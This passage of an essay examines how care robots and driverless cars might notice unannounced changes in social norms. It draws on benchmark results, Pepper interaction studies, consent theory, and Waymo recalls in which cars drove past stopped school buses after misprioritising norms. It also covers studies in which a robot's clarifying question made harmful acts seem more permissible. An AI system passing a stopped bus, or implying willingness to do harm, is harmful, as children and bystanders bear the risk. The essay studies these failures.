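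| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 71 | 86 | 82 | 80.3 |

All three followed the family's norms in more than four fifths of the episodes, possibly because they already knew how Korean families celebrate Seollal. To test this, Kim and colleagues reversed the norms in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. Seven models had passed 57 of the 77 combinations of model and episode under the original norms, and they passed 56 of those 57 again under the reversed ones. The models were evidently following the rules they had received rather than their general knowledge of the holiday.

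This is good evidence that models obey stated norms, even unusual ones. But the researchers supplied the household's rules in advance, and those rules held all week, as if a nurse had told the card-playing robot on Monday not to joke about Arthur's wife. The models never had to notice that a rule in force on Wednesday had lapsed by Thursday, so a model could score 100% on the family's norms and still miss the moment when the card game went wrong.

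Other episodes do change partway through. One household rule forbids speaking to a resident who is on a work call, so a robot that has to offer her tea must wait at the door until the call ends. The rule then stops applying, though its condition was stated beforehand. In another type of episode, somebody corrects the robot after it has started to act.

The episodes closest to the card game test whether the robot notices that a conversation is ending. The robot first has to keep the conversation going. Once the resident gives at least two signs of wanting to stop, such as a closing remark and turning away, it must finish briefly or stay silent. Only the resident's conduct signals the change. The models' average on this skill ranked somewhere between fourth and twelfth of the 15 skills. However, the end of a conversation is a very familiar change, and the researchers guaranteed two clear signs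 of it, while Arthur only put down his cards and looked out of the window.

All the leading models scored lowest in the edition that involved several people, as a card table does. Across the ordinary households, the best model from each of six providers averaged 87.4% on remembering people's preferences and history but only 66.1% on working out what each person knew, believed or felt. A robot may therefore remember that Arthur's wife is ill without realising that Joan hasn't heard.

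The scores also depend on the software around the model. In the ordinary households, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with the researchers' full system, partly because with the minimal interface it often wrote a reply without issuing the command to say it aloud. Before each episode, every model also received a history in which the robot had always behaved correctly. In a real care home, that history would include any mistakes the robot had made, such as misjudging Arthur the day before.

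### Reactions to the robot's own last action

If the robot makes a joke and the players laugh, they may have enjoyed the joke, or they may be laughing at the robot or covering an awkward moment. In the grid simulation, a red X always meant a violation and appeared immediately after it. Video studies have found that people's reactions to robots are seldom so clear.

*Situations of Group-Robot Interaction* (Jarske, Raudaskoski and colleagues, 2025) analyses recordings of eight university students who met the humanoid robot Pepper in two groups. Pepper was in an idle mode, responding to some of what people did but following no script. When a student called Amy said "hi, how are you", it didn't answer. After two seconds, another student, Zoe, repaired the exchange with a simpler "hello", which Pepper returned. To learn from this, a robot would have to recognise that Zoe's "hello" was also a sign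 that it had failed to answer Amy.

Amy later asked where Pepper was from. Pepper said nothing for 4.6 seconds, and a student called Mia joked that it didn't know. When Zoe asked what it liked, Pepper replied, "sorry, I can't for the moment." The group laughed, and Zoe told it she couldn't either. A robot that counted laughter as approval would have scored this reply as a success, but the students were laughing because the reply didn't fit the question. At the card table, the same mistake would make the robot more likely to repeat whatever had embarrassed everyone.

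The students also treated movements as meaningful. When Amy greeted Pepper in Finnish and its head turned away, they took this to mean that it didn't understand the language. They stopped talking to it for a while and discussed its abilities with each other. Jarske and colleagues describe another moment when a small shift in Pepper's gaze led a student to reinterpret what had happened earlier. A robot's "last action" can therefore include a movement that its designers never meant as a message. If the card robot's head happens to turn towards Arthur after Joan's remark, he may think that it is joining in, and a system that checks only its own jokes is unlikely to find the cause of his reaction.

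People also adapt to robots in ways that hide the robots' mistakes. Jarske and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of this. Tuncer and colleagues (2023) found that people design their gestures so that a robot can recognise them, and change them when it doesn't. In health surveys with the robot Pepper, Stommel and colleagues (2022) found that people repeated an answer in another form when Pepper failed to register it. In experiments with the robot Furhat, Majlesi and colleagues (2023) found that people struggled when it responded before they had finished, but learned to adjust how they spoke. In a museum, Rudaz and Licoppe (2024) observed bystanders helping to present a robot's actions as social.

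This cooperation makes a robot easier to use, but it gives the robot less evidence that something is wrong. Residents who have learned that the robot misses hints may stop giving them, and its records will then show a series of card games with no sign of trouble. The eight students were taking a robotics course and had come to explore what Pepper could do, so they were probably more forgiving than people who just wanted to play cards. The recordings are good evidence of what can happen between people and a robot, but not of how often it happens.

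### An occasion that fits nothing on the list

The simulations don't test whether a model would recognise an occasion like the memorial game, which was neither "play" nor "distress". The grid always has one hidden norm, each of the 550 scenes has an applicable norm, and Kim and colleagues designed each of their episodes to have one appropriate outcome. A robot would not do best in any of them by concluding that it didn't recognise the occasion.

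A change in norms can be harder to notice on the road. In 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acknowledged a recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. According to the agency, Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. A closed zone may still have lanes and a road surface, so it can resemble the open freeway in many ways even though almost none of the freeway's ordinary permissions apply. While it developed software to detect such zones, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on freeways, which left the cars less to recognise.

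Emergencies are harder to exclude because they can happen on any street. During a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, a bystander filmed a Waymo car in the road as an ambulance tried to reach the scene. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the car inching forward without clearing the way. An officer apparently spoke to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. The head of the local ambulance service said his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient.

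One video can't show how often this happens, but in July 2026 the regulator reported a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Designers surely expect their cars to meet ambulances, but each emergency rearranges the street differently. A car may have to leave the lane it should normally keep to, and an officer's wave may override a green light.

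### Changing course and keeping promises

Part of noticing that the norms have changed is working out which ones still apply. If the robot has begun a joke about husbands when Arthur puts down his cards, it should stop mid-sentence. But if it has also promised to remind him to telephone his wife at four, it should still do so, even though the subject of his wife has just become painful.

Models are good at changing their behaviour when somebody tells them to. Kim and colleagues tested repair with episodes in which, for example, a resident asked the robot not to discuss something in front of others, or changed her mind about a drink it had just picked up. The robot had to drop the subject or put the drink back. Repair was one of the models' three best skills, with average pass rates of about 88%.

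The models did worse at honouring one person's request when another person wanted something different. In one episode, a wife asks the robot to leave her notebook where it is, and her husband then asks the robot to pass it to him. To pass, the robot must leave the notebook alone throughout, explain the conflict and suggest an alternative, such as reading the notebook where it lies. Other episodes involve keeping a secret from the person who asks about it. Average pass rates for negotiation and for managing relationships, the skills these episodes test, were between 63% and 68%. Repair was measured separately, so a model could pass in both kinds of episode and still fail to keep its promise when somebody interrupted it.

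Conflicts between norms can also make a machine undo a correct change. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals while children get on or off. The bus's flashing red lights and swing-out stop sign are among the clearest cues that the context has changed, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses showing them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains why its cars sometimes drove on when they should have stopped for school buses. The software had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove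 on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Both norms are sensible. In these cases the car had already begun to respond to the bus, but it failed because it gave the wrong norm priority. The card robot could make a similar mistake if it fell silent after Joan's remark, calculated that it was holding up the game, and told a joke to get play moving again. In the 550 simulated scenes, too, stating the rule made models less likely to overlook it, but the share of trials in which they failed by sacrificing either the goal or the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

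Waymo's engineers corrected the priority between the two norms and had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. The company then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The school district in Austin, having documented 19 violations, had asked Waymo for a simpler remedy, which was to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. In November, Topka, director of the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. A district spokesperson said Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 violations, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), and some had occurred after the update.

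Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week and handle them better than human drivers. It also points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. The cars may well fail rarely, but because they share software, one wrong priority can produce the same mistake throughout a fleet.

### Stopping and asking

A robot that is unsure whether Arthur is hurt can stop joking, or it can ask him. How sure it needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as was explicit in the filter's threshold. Asking also has drawbacks, since Arthur may not want to explain himself in front of the others and the question may affect what they expect of each other.

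Models do well at asking when the uncertainty is obvious. Kim and colleagues gave them ambiguous instructions, such as a request for "that box" when there were two. The robot could ask which one, or bring one and correct a mistake once, provided the attempt was easy to undo. Average pass rates were again about 88%. But the most common failure in the safety edition was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without calling a responsible adult who was at home. Models apparently find it easier to recognise an ambiguous instruction than to recognise that a situation has become too much to handle alone.

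The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

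Asking helps only if the answer is good, so the robot has to treat the answer as another piece of evidence. The bus's strobing red lights and two extended arms would have been good reason to doubt a "no" and ask again. In the card game, a nurse across the room might say Arthur is fine because she sees him with friends, even though the robot has just watched him miss his turn.

The other drivers were no better guide, since four cars had passed the bus before the assistant replied and another followed the Waymo car past it. An agent that learned norms only from what most people do might have concluded that nobody needed to stop. It would have needed to know that people demand that other drivers stop even when many of them fail to do so.

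Stopping is not always the cautious choice, either. A stationary car can block an ambulance, and a robot that stops dealing can draw everyone's attention to Arthur when he would rather the game went on. The robot might do better to keep dealing and leave out the jokes.

On 9 November 2026, the regulator announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the school-bus recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Correcting the known fault was evidently not enough at first, and the regulator has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

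### A test of noticing

A more decisive test would signal the change only through the participants' conduct. Kim and colleagues could adapt their Seollal week so that the family serves elders first until Wednesday, then starts serving children first without announcing it, and looks uncomfortable when the robot keeps to the old order. A card-game version could use recordings of real players, since simulated residents may give clearer signs than people do.

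Half the episodes should contain no change but look similar at first. Arthur would put down his cards in both halves, in one because of Joan's remark and in the other because his tea had arrived. Without the second half, a robot could get a perfect score by falling silent whenever anyone put down a card. The researchers could then calculate

D = H − F

where H is the share of changed episodes in which the robot adapts before making another unwelcome joke, and F is the share of unchanged episodes in which it adapts anyway. A robot that never stops joking has H = 0 and F = 0. One that always stops has H = 1 and F = 1. Both score 0, as they should, because neither can tell the two kinds of episode apart.

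Suppose a better robot catches 80% of changes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the unchanged episodes, for a score of 0.7. If only one real game in 50 turns hostile, in 1,000 games it would catch 16 of the 20 changes and raise 98 false alarms, so only about one in seven of its interventions would be warranted. Researchers should therefore report missed changes and false alarms separately, so that each care home can decide which is worse.

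They should also run every episode a second time with someone stating the new norm aloud. A robot that adapts only when told can follow the norm but hasn't noticed the change. A robot that fails both times may have trouble carrying out the norm, in which case better perception alone won't help.

The researchers could decide which episodes contain a change in norms by asking each player separately afterwards. Where the players disagree, as they might about the memorial game, either asking or staying quiet should count as a good response. Where they agree, an unnecessary question should count against the robot, because otherwise it could pass the test by asking Arthur after every hand whether he was all right.

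## Who may change the context, and who answers for the result

When the robot asks Arthur whether it may go on joking, it is asking for his consent. Consent can make an otherwise wrong action acceptable, as when an invitation turns trespass into a visit. But not everyone can give it. Arthur can tell the robot that jokes about his memory are fine, but Joan can't do so on his behalf because she lacks standing, the recognised authority to make a claim on others. If people can renegotiate a context as they go, as the idea of extended norms implies, a robot has to know which parts of it each person has the standing to change.

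### Consent

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue in *When Exceptions Are the Norm* that robots need to understand consent even in small matters, such as when a robot waiter may take away a plate. They borrow their categories from the common law on intentional torts, deliberate wrongs for which the victim can claim damages.

| Form of consent | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | the person is willing | a woman holds out her glass and asks someone to fetch her water |
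| Apparent | she hasn't consented, but the other person reasonably believes she has | a man in a coffee queue hugs a stranger from behind, taking her for his wife |
| Presumed | the other person knows she hasn't consented, but reasonably believes she would if asked | someone pushes a child out of the way of traffic, and the child breaks his arm |
| Constructive | she may even object, but a reasonable person would agree | a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |
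| Reluctant | she goes along without wanting to | a taxi passenger says nothing when the driver takes a route that she associates with a past trauma |

On this account, actual consent is a state of mind, and words and gestures are only evidence of it. If Arthur forces a laugh at a joke about his wife, the robot may have his apparent consent to another. His apparent consent would partly excuse that joke, but it would still wrong him, and the excuse would lapse once the robot learned that he minded. The taxi driver might escape legal liability because the passenger kept quiet. Sarathy and colleagues think the driver should still look for another route, so the law sets too low a standard for everyday conduct.

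Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, agrees voluntarily, and knows enough to make the decision. She can also limit her consent or withdraw it. A diner who says "not yet" to a waiter with a bottle is withholding consent for the moment, and one who will accept only a 1991 Argentinian Malbec is making it conditional. Arthur's "Carry on, but leave my wife out of it" is also conditional consent.

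Capacity is the hardest of these conditions to apply in a care home. A resident with dementia may be unable to weigh up an operation but still know whether he minds a joke. A robot that treated his diagnosis as cancelling everything he agreed to would take away decisions he can still make, but if it ignored the diagnosis, people could talk him into things he is unable to weigh up.

The framework is a research proposal based on legal doctrine and short invented cases. It mostly concerns what one person may do to another, but a change of context affects everyone present, so the robot must also identify whom each norm protects. Arthur can waive a norm that protects only him. The players can decide together who deals first, because that norm only helps them coordinate. But none of them can waive a norm that protects the family at the next table.

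### False declarations

Suppose a man the robot has never met sits down beside Margaret, a confused resident, says "I'm her carer", and asks which tablets she takes. Meanwhile, Joan answers Ruth's objection with "It's only a game." Both statements could be false, but for different reasons.

Whether the man is Margaret's carer depends on arrangements made before he spoke, not on his saying so, and the robot can check with a nurse. But "It's only a game" can become true if the others accept it, through the kind of accommodation Lewis described. Joan knows best how she meant her remark, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how Arthur should take it. If Arthur said "It's only a game", that would be good evidence that he consented.

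A bare claim is weak evidence if an impostor would make it too. Imagine that 19 out of 20 strangers who ask about a resident's tablets are genuine carers, and that all 20 say they are. The claim then leaves the chance of an impostor at 1 in 20. If 95% of genuine carers can show a staff pass and only 1% of impostors can, seeing a pass lowers the chance to

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00055

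or about 1 in 1,800. These numbers are invented, but they show why the robot should ask for something that is hard to fake instead of asking the man to repeat himself.

As with the filter's threshold, how much evidence the robot should require depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and here also on whether anyone could undo it. If the man wants a chair, the robot can bring one without knowing who he is, but it should know before telling him about Margaret's tablets, because it can't take that information back. If he shouts that she is choking, it should call a nurse immediately, because a false alarm does little harm.

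The robot can therefore accept almost anyone's claim if it would give people more protection. It should require better evidence for a claim that would remove protection, preferably from the person who would lose it. Under this policy, the robot stops the jokes for now when Ruth says "That's not funny", and doesn't restart them just because Joan says "It's only a game". Ruth could abuse the policy by objecting to everything, so Arthur should be able to overrule her about jokes that make fun of him.

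Apparent consent also suggests how to judge a robot that has believed a lie. If the man showed a convincing forgery, the robot's belief was reasonable and most of the blame falls on him. If the robot simply took his word, the people who designed it to do so share the blame, though Margaret has lost her privacy in either case.

### Whether the robot can be a party

The robot could take part in these negotiations as well as listen to them. In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) bases an account of robots as social agents on "face", a term from politeness theory for the public self-image that people want to protect. Face includes the wish to have others' approval and to be free from imposition. Jackson counts an action as social if it threatens or supports somebody's face. A robot that asks people to move out of its way imposes on them, so it can act socially even if it has no intentions.

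But Jackson also distinguishes what a user can observe from what a developer knows. A robot that responds badly to insults may seem to a user to have face of its own, while its developer knows it has none. This suggests a limited role for the robot at the card table. It can propose a rule, object to a remark or remind Joan of what Arthur said, because these all affect the players. But it has nothing of its own to concede, so if the players split two against two over jokes about illness, its vote shouldn't break the tie.

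Sarathy and colleagues raise the possibility of a larger role, in which a robot resolves conflicts as the law's "reasonable person" by analysing the facts without bias. The players might well accept the robot's verdict because it has no personal ties to them. They could also mistake the verdict for a neutral one, even though the manufacturer's choices had shaped the robot's standard of what is reasonable. It is easier to defend a robot that protests against abuse. Screaming at a robot may distress an onlooker, so the robot can object for the onlooker's sake, whether or not anyone needs the robot's own consent.

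### Questions that weaken norms

Even a robot without a vote can influence the others by asking a question. Suppose someone orders a robot to punch "the student" when two students are in the room. Dialogue systems typically ask about an ambiguity before they check whether the action is permissible, so the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" If the answer is Alice, the robot refuses, but its question has already implied that it would punch one of them, and it hasn't refused to punch Bob. Jackson suggests that people draw this inference because they expect a cooperative speaker to ask only for information that affects what happens next.

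With Tom Williams, Jackson tested whether such questions also change what people themselves think is permissible. In the first experiment, participants read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of them, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. One group then imagined telling the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other imagined telling it to destroy "the computer". In both cases the robot asked whether they meant the one on the left or the right, and everyone repeated the ratings.

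The second experiment used videos of a person talking to Pepper, with "knock over" in place of "destroy". In a third, a man alone in an office with Pepper asked it to steal "the cash box" for him. One group saw Pepper ask whether he meant the green box or the red one, and the other saw it explain that it couldn't steal either one because stealing was forbidden. This time participants gave ratings only after the video.

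The last two columns of the table give Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the results are if the groups really differ than if they don't.

| Experiment | People analysed | Groups compared | Participants' own view | Their view of what the robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 | question about destroying or about inspecting | 107 | 9,398 |
| Video | 58 | question about knocking over or about inspecting | 310 | 331 |
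| Video | 80 | question about stealing or refusal to steal | 19 | 12,924 |

In all three experiments, people who had seen the robot ask about a harmful action rated the action as more permissible than the comparison group did. In the first two, this was relative to their own earlier ratings. In the second experiment, participants' own views differed between the groups by about one standard deviation, which is large, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6.

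The first two experiments don't isolate the effect of the robot's question, because the groups also heard different requests. Jackson acknowledges that hearing a polite, sensible person ask the robot to knock over a computer might have been enough to make it seem acceptable. The third experiment avoids this problem because both groups heard the same request. But nobody saw the request without a reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

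It is also unclear whether people became more tolerant of damage to laboratory equipment or inferred that these computers were already broken. In the second case, they would have kept the norm but changed their minds about whether it applied, treating the robot's question as a cue about the context. The experiments recorded only what people reported straight after a short scene, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes behaviour.

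The refusal in the third experiment came from software that Jackson and Williams wrote to avoid the problem. It simulates every possible meaning of an ambiguous order and checks whether each is permissible and feasible. If several are, the robot asks which one the person meant. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and carries it out. If none is, it explains why it can't comply.

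This works because the designers have already told the robot that stealing is forbidden. But nobody has yet decided whether the robot may joke about illness, so when it asks Arthur, the software has nothing to rule out. The robot can at least avoid questions that assume an answer. For example, it can ask "Shall I leave out the jokes?" instead of "Shall I tease Arthur or Ruth next?", which assumes that teasing is still welcome.

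Some questions are best not asked. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a cleaner in a hospital room who finds empty food cartons next to a patient's get-well cards. The cleaner can throw out the cartons without asking, but even asking whether to throw out the cards might be inappropriate, because it would suggest that the cleaner saw them as rubbish.

### Practices that harden

*Robot Rulez!?* offers an alternative to the view that social practices consist of following rules. It distinguishes "maximally loose" practices from "maximally rigid" ones. At the card table, following suit is close to the rigid extreme, while teasing is close to the loose one. Getting a robot to function as people do in loose practices is technically difficult, but the paper also raises the normative worry that robots may make such practices too rigid.

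This could happen in the card game. The robot has stored Arthur's instruction to leave his wife out of it. A month later he tells a funny story about her himself, and the others join in. If the robot reminds them of the rule, it will be enforcing Arthur's own instruction against him. Or suppose the players sometimes let Arthur take back a card when he is tired. A robot that keeps score has to know whether the first card counts, so the players may have to turn an occasional kindness into a house rule.

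A designer could give each stored rule an expiry date, after which the robot checks with the person who asked for the rule. Some rigidity is also welcome, because a quiet player may be glad of a rule that a bolder player can't dismiss with a laugh.

The other worry in *Robot Rulez!?* is that we would have to recognise robots as co-authors of our practices, or even as persons. The robot does seem to be a co-author in a weak sense, since its question to Arthur helped produce the rule about his wife. But that doesn't imply it is a person. The chess clock changed how people play chess without anyone having to recognise it as a player. The comparison is weaker if a robot can object to a rule and argue for a better one, though the robot would still have nothing to lose by the outcome.

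A robot that adapts to its users must also decide whose conduct counts when they disagree. If it goes by the majority, three players who enjoy jokes about Arthur will outvote him on a matter that mainly concerns him. It may also misread all the players if it relies on what they say and do in front of each other. Each may dislike the jokes but laugh because the others seem to enjoy them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. When the robot joins in, it makes a norm that nobody wants appear to have more support. Asking each player in private would help, though some may still give the answer they think the home expects.

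Changing norms are also hard to recognise, because the first people to abandon a norm look like people who are breaking it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, declining a handshake could seem rude, but within weeks offering one seemed careless. A robot that updates slowly would have kept offering its hand, while one that updates quickly might mistake a single rude visitor for the start of a trend. A robot's behaviour can also affect the norms it is trying to follow. If it understands only curt orders, residents may get used to giving them, and perhaps start speaking to each other that way.

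### Who answers for a bad joke

Suppose Arthur complains that the robot joked during the card game held in memory of his wife. If the designers fixed its contexts beforehand, the manager can find the entry in the specification that permits teasing during card games and ask the manufacturer why it is there. Relatives and inspectors could have read that entry before the robot arrived. If the players settle the context as they go, responsibility is harder to assign. Joan told the first funny story, Arthur smiled, and the robot joined in, perhaps using a language model whose output nobody can explain.

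Someone who favours negotiation can reply that, under the specification, the robot did nothing wrong. The memorial game matched the entry for card games, so the home's records would show full compliance even though the robot made a cruel remark. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats compliance with the specification as proof of good conduct. The record is still useful, because it shows the manufacturer which entry to change and helps provide the explanation that Arthur is owed along with an apology.

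Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, show in detail what a traceable design might look like. Their example is a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses medicine, so respecting the user's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. People make the moral choice beforehand, and the robot only carries it out. Doctors, nurses, carers and patients would discuss what matters in such a case, and engineers would write the group's conclusions as rules of the form "when A then B unless C", where "unless C" is a "defeater" that states when the rule doesn't hold.

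To decide fairly, these people should imagine that they don't know what position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A nurse would have to consider that she might be the one refusing the tablets. Townsend and colleagues use a diagram called a decision ladder to show which steps the robot can handle, such as noticing that a dose is due, and which need human judgement, such as ranking autonomy against harm. They arrive at four rules:

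- If the medicine is critical and urgent, the robot gives it and calls for support immediately.
- If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours.
- If it isn't critical, the robot doesn't give it and counts the refusal.
- After ten such refusals, the robot calls for support and resets the count.

Townsend and colleagues claim that this makes it possible to audit how a decision came about, and a mismatch in their own rules supports the claim. In the English version, the two-hour rule covers medicines of moderate or low urgency. In the formal version that a machine would run, the exception applies only when urgency is below medium, so a medicine of medium urgency falls under the immediate rule. Anyone can find the mismatch by comparing two short passages. A similar fault in a system that had learned from examples might be discovered only after the system had treated many people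 wrongly.

The rules also illustrate the objection to fixing contexts in advance. They take into account how critical and urgent the medicine is, but not whether the user has the capacity to refuse it. The robot would respond in the same way to a clear-headed woman who declines a critical drug and a man who declines it because he thinks the nurse is poisoning him. Under Sarathy and colleagues' conditions for consent, this difference could decide whether the robot may proceed at all. Townsend and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee that people will think of every exception, and note that real cases may require assessing the user's cognitive state. They have yet to gather the views of doctors, carers and patients, so the four rules are an illustration and nobody has shown that they work in practice.

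### A few fixed norms and a log

Here too, a natural compromise is to let the manufacturer fix some norms and the residents decide the rest, provided that no participant can suspend the fixed norms and that the robot logs each change it accepts. The law already has norms that the people they protect can't waive. Sarathy and colleagues note that in Massachusetts, the victim's consent is no defence to a charge of assault and battery with a dangerous weapon.

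Norms that protect people who aren't there to agree, such as the one against revealing what the care records say about Arthur's wife, are good candidates for norms that the players can't set aside by agreement. So are the norms that make consent possible. If the players could agree that nobody may object later, they would be giving up their ability to consent. The robot should therefore always let a person withdraw, whatever he said at the start of the game.

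A norm that no participant can suspend may still need exceptions. If Arthur collapses over his cards and a paramedic asks what medicine he takes, a robot that never discussed care records at the card table would endanger him. The designers can write that exception in the form Townsend and colleagues use, but the players still couldn't add their own exceptions in the middle of a hand.

Outsiders write the fixed norms, so the list may reflect their own customs. A manufacturer might think a ban on swearing is harmless, while four retired dockers might find it insufferable. This is a reason to keep the list short, show it to the residents before the robot arrives, and let them challenge it between games.

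For everything else, the log would show how the robot came to believe that a norm had changed. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | no jokes about Arthur's wife |
| Source | Arthur: "Carry on, but leave my wife out of it" |
| Standing | the request concerns his own marriage |
| Evidence of agreement | the others resumed play, and nobody objected |
| Review | ask Arthur privately in a week |

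The log makes it easier to divide responsibility. If the robot broke a fixed norm, the manufacturer should answer for it. If Joan falsely told the robot that Arthur had agreed to something, she bears some of the blame, and so does whoever let the robot accept her word. But the entries record the robot's interpretation, which may be wrong. The robot might correctly observe that Arthur laughed but wrongly conclude that he agreed, so the log should keep observations and conclusions apart. If a language model writes the entries, the reason it states may also differ from what produced its behaviour.

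Logging also has drawbacks for the residents. A list of the subjects that hurt Arthur is sensitive, and the players may tease each other less freely if they know that the robot keeps a log. The robot could store the agreed rule without keeping a recording of the conversation, and delete the rule when it lapses. That would protect the residents' privacy but leave an investigator less to examine.

### Comparing the designs

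Researchers could partly answer whether the compromise works better than a fully specified robot by testing both in care homes. Each home would use both designs for several months, in random order. One robot would follow a fixed list of contexts, and the other would have a few fixed norms, accept changes from the residents and log them. The researchers would compare harm, complaints and traceability.

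To measure harm, they could question residents privately after a sample of games, without telling the interviewers which robot the home was using. Complaints alone would be a poor measure, because residents may complain less about a robot they have given up on, or more about one that seems to listen. Actors could also make false declarations, such as claiming to be a carer and asking for invented records, to test what each robot accepts.

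The comparison would have to be large. If one game in 50 causes real distress under one design and one in 100 under the other, the researchers would need about 2,300 games with each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty homes playing five games a week each would need 23 weeks per design, and somewhat longer in practice because games in the same home resemble each other.

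To test traceability, two investigators could separately examine the records of each incident and name its cause. The researchers would check whether the two agreed, then replay the episode to see whether correcting that cause prevented the mistake. They should include incidents reported only in the interviews, since the fixed robot's records might show nothing wrong on the afternoon of the memorial game. If the negotiating robot caused less distress but left more incidents unexplained, each home would still have to decide how much distress to accept for better explanations, and the residents who would bear that distress should have a say.
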